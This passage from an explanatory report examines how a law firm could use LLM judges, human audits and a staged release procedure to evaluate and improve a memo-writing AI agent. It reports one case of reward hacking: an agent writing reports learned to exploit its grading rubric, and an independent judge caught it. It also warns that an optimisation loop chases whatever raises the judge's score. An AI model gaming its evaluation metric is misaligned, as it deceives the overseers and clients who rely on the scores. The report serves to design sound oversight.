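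Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The average correlation was 0.39 across developers and 0.44 within them, and the most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that a model from another family did not share fewer errors with the original judge. Across six combinations, the gain was largest where the errors were least similar.

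Adding judges doesn't solve the problem either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges were worth only about two votes on the same kind of task. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points when they replaced one or two of the strongest judges in panels of five or seven with weaker ones whose errors overlapped less.

Most of this evidence comes from short classification questions, which are unlike memos. *SLR-Eval* (2026) is closer to office work because its judges marked software specifications against rubrics. Taking the majority of nine verdicts agreed with one human reviewer 92.4% of the time and with the other 89.7%, which was only about one percentage point better than a single verdict, despite requiring nine times as many verdicts.

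The law firm can test its own judges before it pays for a panel. Suppose the partners grade 100 memos and each of two judges is wrong about 16 of them. If the errors were unrelated, both judges would be wrong about the same memo two or three times. If it happens nine times, the correlation is

(0.09 − 0.16 × 0.16) / (0.16 × 0.84) = 0.48

and the two judges together are worth 1.35 votes. This is a rough estimate, since Kohli's figures settled only at around 200 items.

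#### Disagreement as a warning

Panels are more useful for finding doubtful cases than for settling them. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. When at least one dissented, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. People reviewing every question with a dissent would have seen 90% of the panel's errors, but they would have had to read 68% of the questions.

Agreement among judges, even when unanimous, is weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it seems. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), judges predicted the results of A/B tests, which show different versions of something to different users. The judges agreed with one another three to four times more strongly than with the actual results. When two panels had to be unanimous, they reached a verdict on only 21% of the tests, and those verdicts still had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of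 just 0.39 with the actual results.

### Expert audits and escalation

People outside the loop can find mistakes that all the judges share. They can't read everything, so the firm has to choose a sample. Doubtful cases are the most useful to read, but a sample of only those would make the agent look worse than it is.

The solution is to choose the sampling rates in advance and correct for them. Suppose the agent also writes 160 internal case summaries a month, and two judges disagree on 40 of them. The partners read half of those 40 and a tenth of the other 120. They find eight bad summaries among the 20 disputed ones they read and one among the 12 undisputed ones. Each bad summary found in the disputed group represents two, and each one found in the undisputed group represents ten, so the estimate is 8 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 26 bad summaries, or 16% of the 160. Without the correction, the estimate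 would be 9 out of 32, or 28%.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) develops this approach by treating the experts' ratings as the quantity to estimate and using the judge's cheap ratings to make the estimate more precise. But Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, correcting its bias can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

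When two partners grade the same summary, the firm should keep both grades. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when people disagree, combining their labels often makes model judges appear to match or surpass them. An audit can also miss rare errors. If the partners read 50 summaries and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%.

#### Sending uncertain cases to people

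Escalation saves expert time by having the judge decide only the cases it is sure about. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge gives a verdict only if its uncertainty is below a threshold. Human labels determine the threshold, which keeps the error rate of those verdicts under a chosen limit with high confidence. Otherwise, the judge searches the web for more information, and if it is still too uncertain, it flags the case for a person.

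The limit applies only to work like the labelled examples, so it may not hold after the agent changes. Meeting it also leaves more cases to people if the judge's uncertainty doesn't predict its errors well. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which sends uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge, found that every model judge it tested was confident but close to chance on prose without a reference answer. Escalation may therefore miss many of the client memos that most need a partner's review, so the firm should also audit a random sample of the judge's confident verdicts.

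### Keeping the judge up to date

A judge's error rates can change whenever the agent changes, so the firm has to measure them again after each release of the agent. It may also need to change the judge. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) reports that a long automated search stalled when the evaluation procedure stayed fixed.

Retuning the judge on the partners' latest grades, the obvious remedy, could leave the firm with no fixed standard to compare with. *The Eval Rubric Pulled By Two Drift Vectors* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, warns that the partners' standards may have drifted as well, in which case the retuned judge would follow them. A related tianpan.co post, *The Eval That Converges, Then Quietly Collapses* (2026), recommends keeping three to five raters who never see changes to the rubric. Both posts offer arguments without data. Partners can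 also have good reasons to change their standards, so a disagreement with the separate raters doesn't show which group is right.

A less expensive safeguard is to have a second judge score newly written work. *Autorubric* (2026) used feedback from Gemini 3 Flash to revise an agent's instructions for writing reviews. GPT-5.4-mini then scored new reviews, which averaged 0.58 with the original vague instructions, 0.74 with the revised ones, and 0.78 with instructions prepared by experts. This suggests that the improvement wasn't specific to Gemini's judgments, though the two judges may share some biases.

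#### Letting the metric change with the agent

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to Scale AI's similarly titled article) improves the metric and the agent together. The system builds a metric from small detectors that each look for one kind of fault. It searches for combinations that agree with ten reference examples, guided also by the consensus on unlabelled outputs. A separate reference set, which the search never reads, serves as an audit. People can inspect the detectors, unlike a judge's weights.

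The group tested the system on writing code, querying company databases and writing reports. On held-out tasks, the evolved metric produced 88–110% of the improvement that the same loop achieved with correct answers or the best available rubric.

While writing reports, the agent learned to exploit the rubric. An independent judge detected this, and adding one detector fixed it. A judge told what the task was then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it picked a winner. Without the safeguards that tied the metric to reference examples, the metric collapsed into a detector that found nothing useful.

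The law firm's partners could grade ten memos in an afternoon, so the method would be practical. But only the report-writing test resembles their work, and models judged its results. A metric that matches the partners on nine of ten memos could have a true agreement rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. A search that tries many metrics is also likely to find one that matches by luck, so the separate audit set matters as much as the ten examples.

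### How much authority the judge should have

Some developers let a judge decide what happens next. In Anthropic's Outcomes, work ends when the judge passes it. At the compliance company Vanta, an AI verifier reviews audit evidence, and people and agents rely on its judgment for their next step, according to Vanta's *build verifiers for messy problems*. The Next Web's *The Eval Stack* reports that the company Sixtyfour releases a product change only if its evaluation system shows a clear improvement. For some of Sixtyfour's hardest cases, human investigators establish the answer first, which gives its tests a firmer basis than a judge's opinion of a memo.

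Wahi would make the judge an adviser whose approval can't override a failed check. A loop searches for whatever raises the score, so even occasional errors by the judge become dangerous if it has final authority.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) focuses more on when agents are changed. Its *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* advises against letting agents modify themselves while in use, because noisy feedback can make them worse and a bad update can affect every running copy. It recommends testing changes offline and releasing them gradually. AWS still uses model judges for subjective quality, so its offline tests could catch a broken prompt but might approve one that exploits the judge. It gives no experimental results to support its advice.

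These positions mostly concern different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Letting a judge end the revision of one memo is reasonable if a lawyer reads the result. Letting it approve a permanent change to the agent is much riskier, since one wrong verdict can affect every later memo. Ding and colleagues place both a model's opinion and human judgment in the lowest band of evidence for checking research. There is often no stronger evidence of a memo's quality, so the partners' verdict should prevail, because they set the standard and answer to the client.

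### A release procedure for the memo agent

Suppose the firm has 100 past client questions. It gives 60 to the prompt loop, holds out 40, and then adds one impossible case. The loop generates a new instruction, "Give the client a clear yes or no."

1. **Check the edit.** A script rejects the edit if it changes too many instructions, breaks the memo's format or tells the agent to contact clients. It also shows a lawyer every line that the edit deletes, so that nobody removes something like the tax rules unnoticed.

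2. **Test the checks.** Someone changes the notice period in ten good memos and adds a promised refund to ten others. All 20 must fail. If one passes, the firm repairs the scripts or the rubric before going on.

3. **Run the held-out questions.** The agent answers them with the old prompt and the new one, and the same judge scores both sets without knowing which is which. The judge passes 20 of the old memos and 27 of the new ones. Ten questions went from fail to pass and three went the other way. If the edit made no difference, a result at least this favourable would occur about 5% of the time.

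4. **Ask the partners.** They compare the old and new memos for 20 of the held-out questions, in random order and without the judge's scores. The edit needs 15 wins. It gets nine, because the new memos give a firm answer even when the contract leaves the question open. The firm rejects the edit, although the judge liked it.

5. **Try the new prompt on a quarter of the work.** The loop's next proposal is "State your recommendation first, then list what remains uncertain." It passes the earlier steps and wins 16 of the 20 comparisons. For three weeks, the agent uses it for ten of the firm's 40 weekly memos. The firm restores the old prompt if a memo contains a serious new kind of error, or if lawyers find at least 12 of the 30 memos unfit to send.

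6. **Release it and keep measuring.** Lawyers record their own verdict on each memo before they see the judge's. They also read a few drafts that the judge rejected, because otherwise the firm would never learn about false fails. The firm uses these grades to update the judge's error rates and correct its pass rate, and keeps the old prompt in case it needs to go back.

The partners' comparison takes about 13 hours, at 20 minutes for each of 40 memos, so the firm should combine several small edits into one release. The requirement of 15 wins is strict. An edit that makes no difference would meet it 2% of the time, but even one that partners prefer in 70% of comparisons would meet it only 42% of the time. The firm could accept 14 wins if it is more worried about losing good edits than about releasing edits that don't help.

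Even a strict test lets some bad edits through if the firm uses it often enough. If 20 worthless edits reached the partners, there would be a 34% chance that at least one would win 15 comparisons. The three-week trial is another chance to catch such an edit. If a quarter of the memos that pass the judge are normally bad, the limit of 12 would cause a false alarm about 5% of the time. If the new prompt raised the share of bad memos to half, the limit would catch the increase about 90% of the time.

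A quarter of the memos that the judge passes are unfit to send, so a lawyer still has to read every final version, which takes about 13 hours a week for 40 memos. If each memo goes through five versions, using the judge saves the 53 hours a week it would take to read the four earlier drafts.
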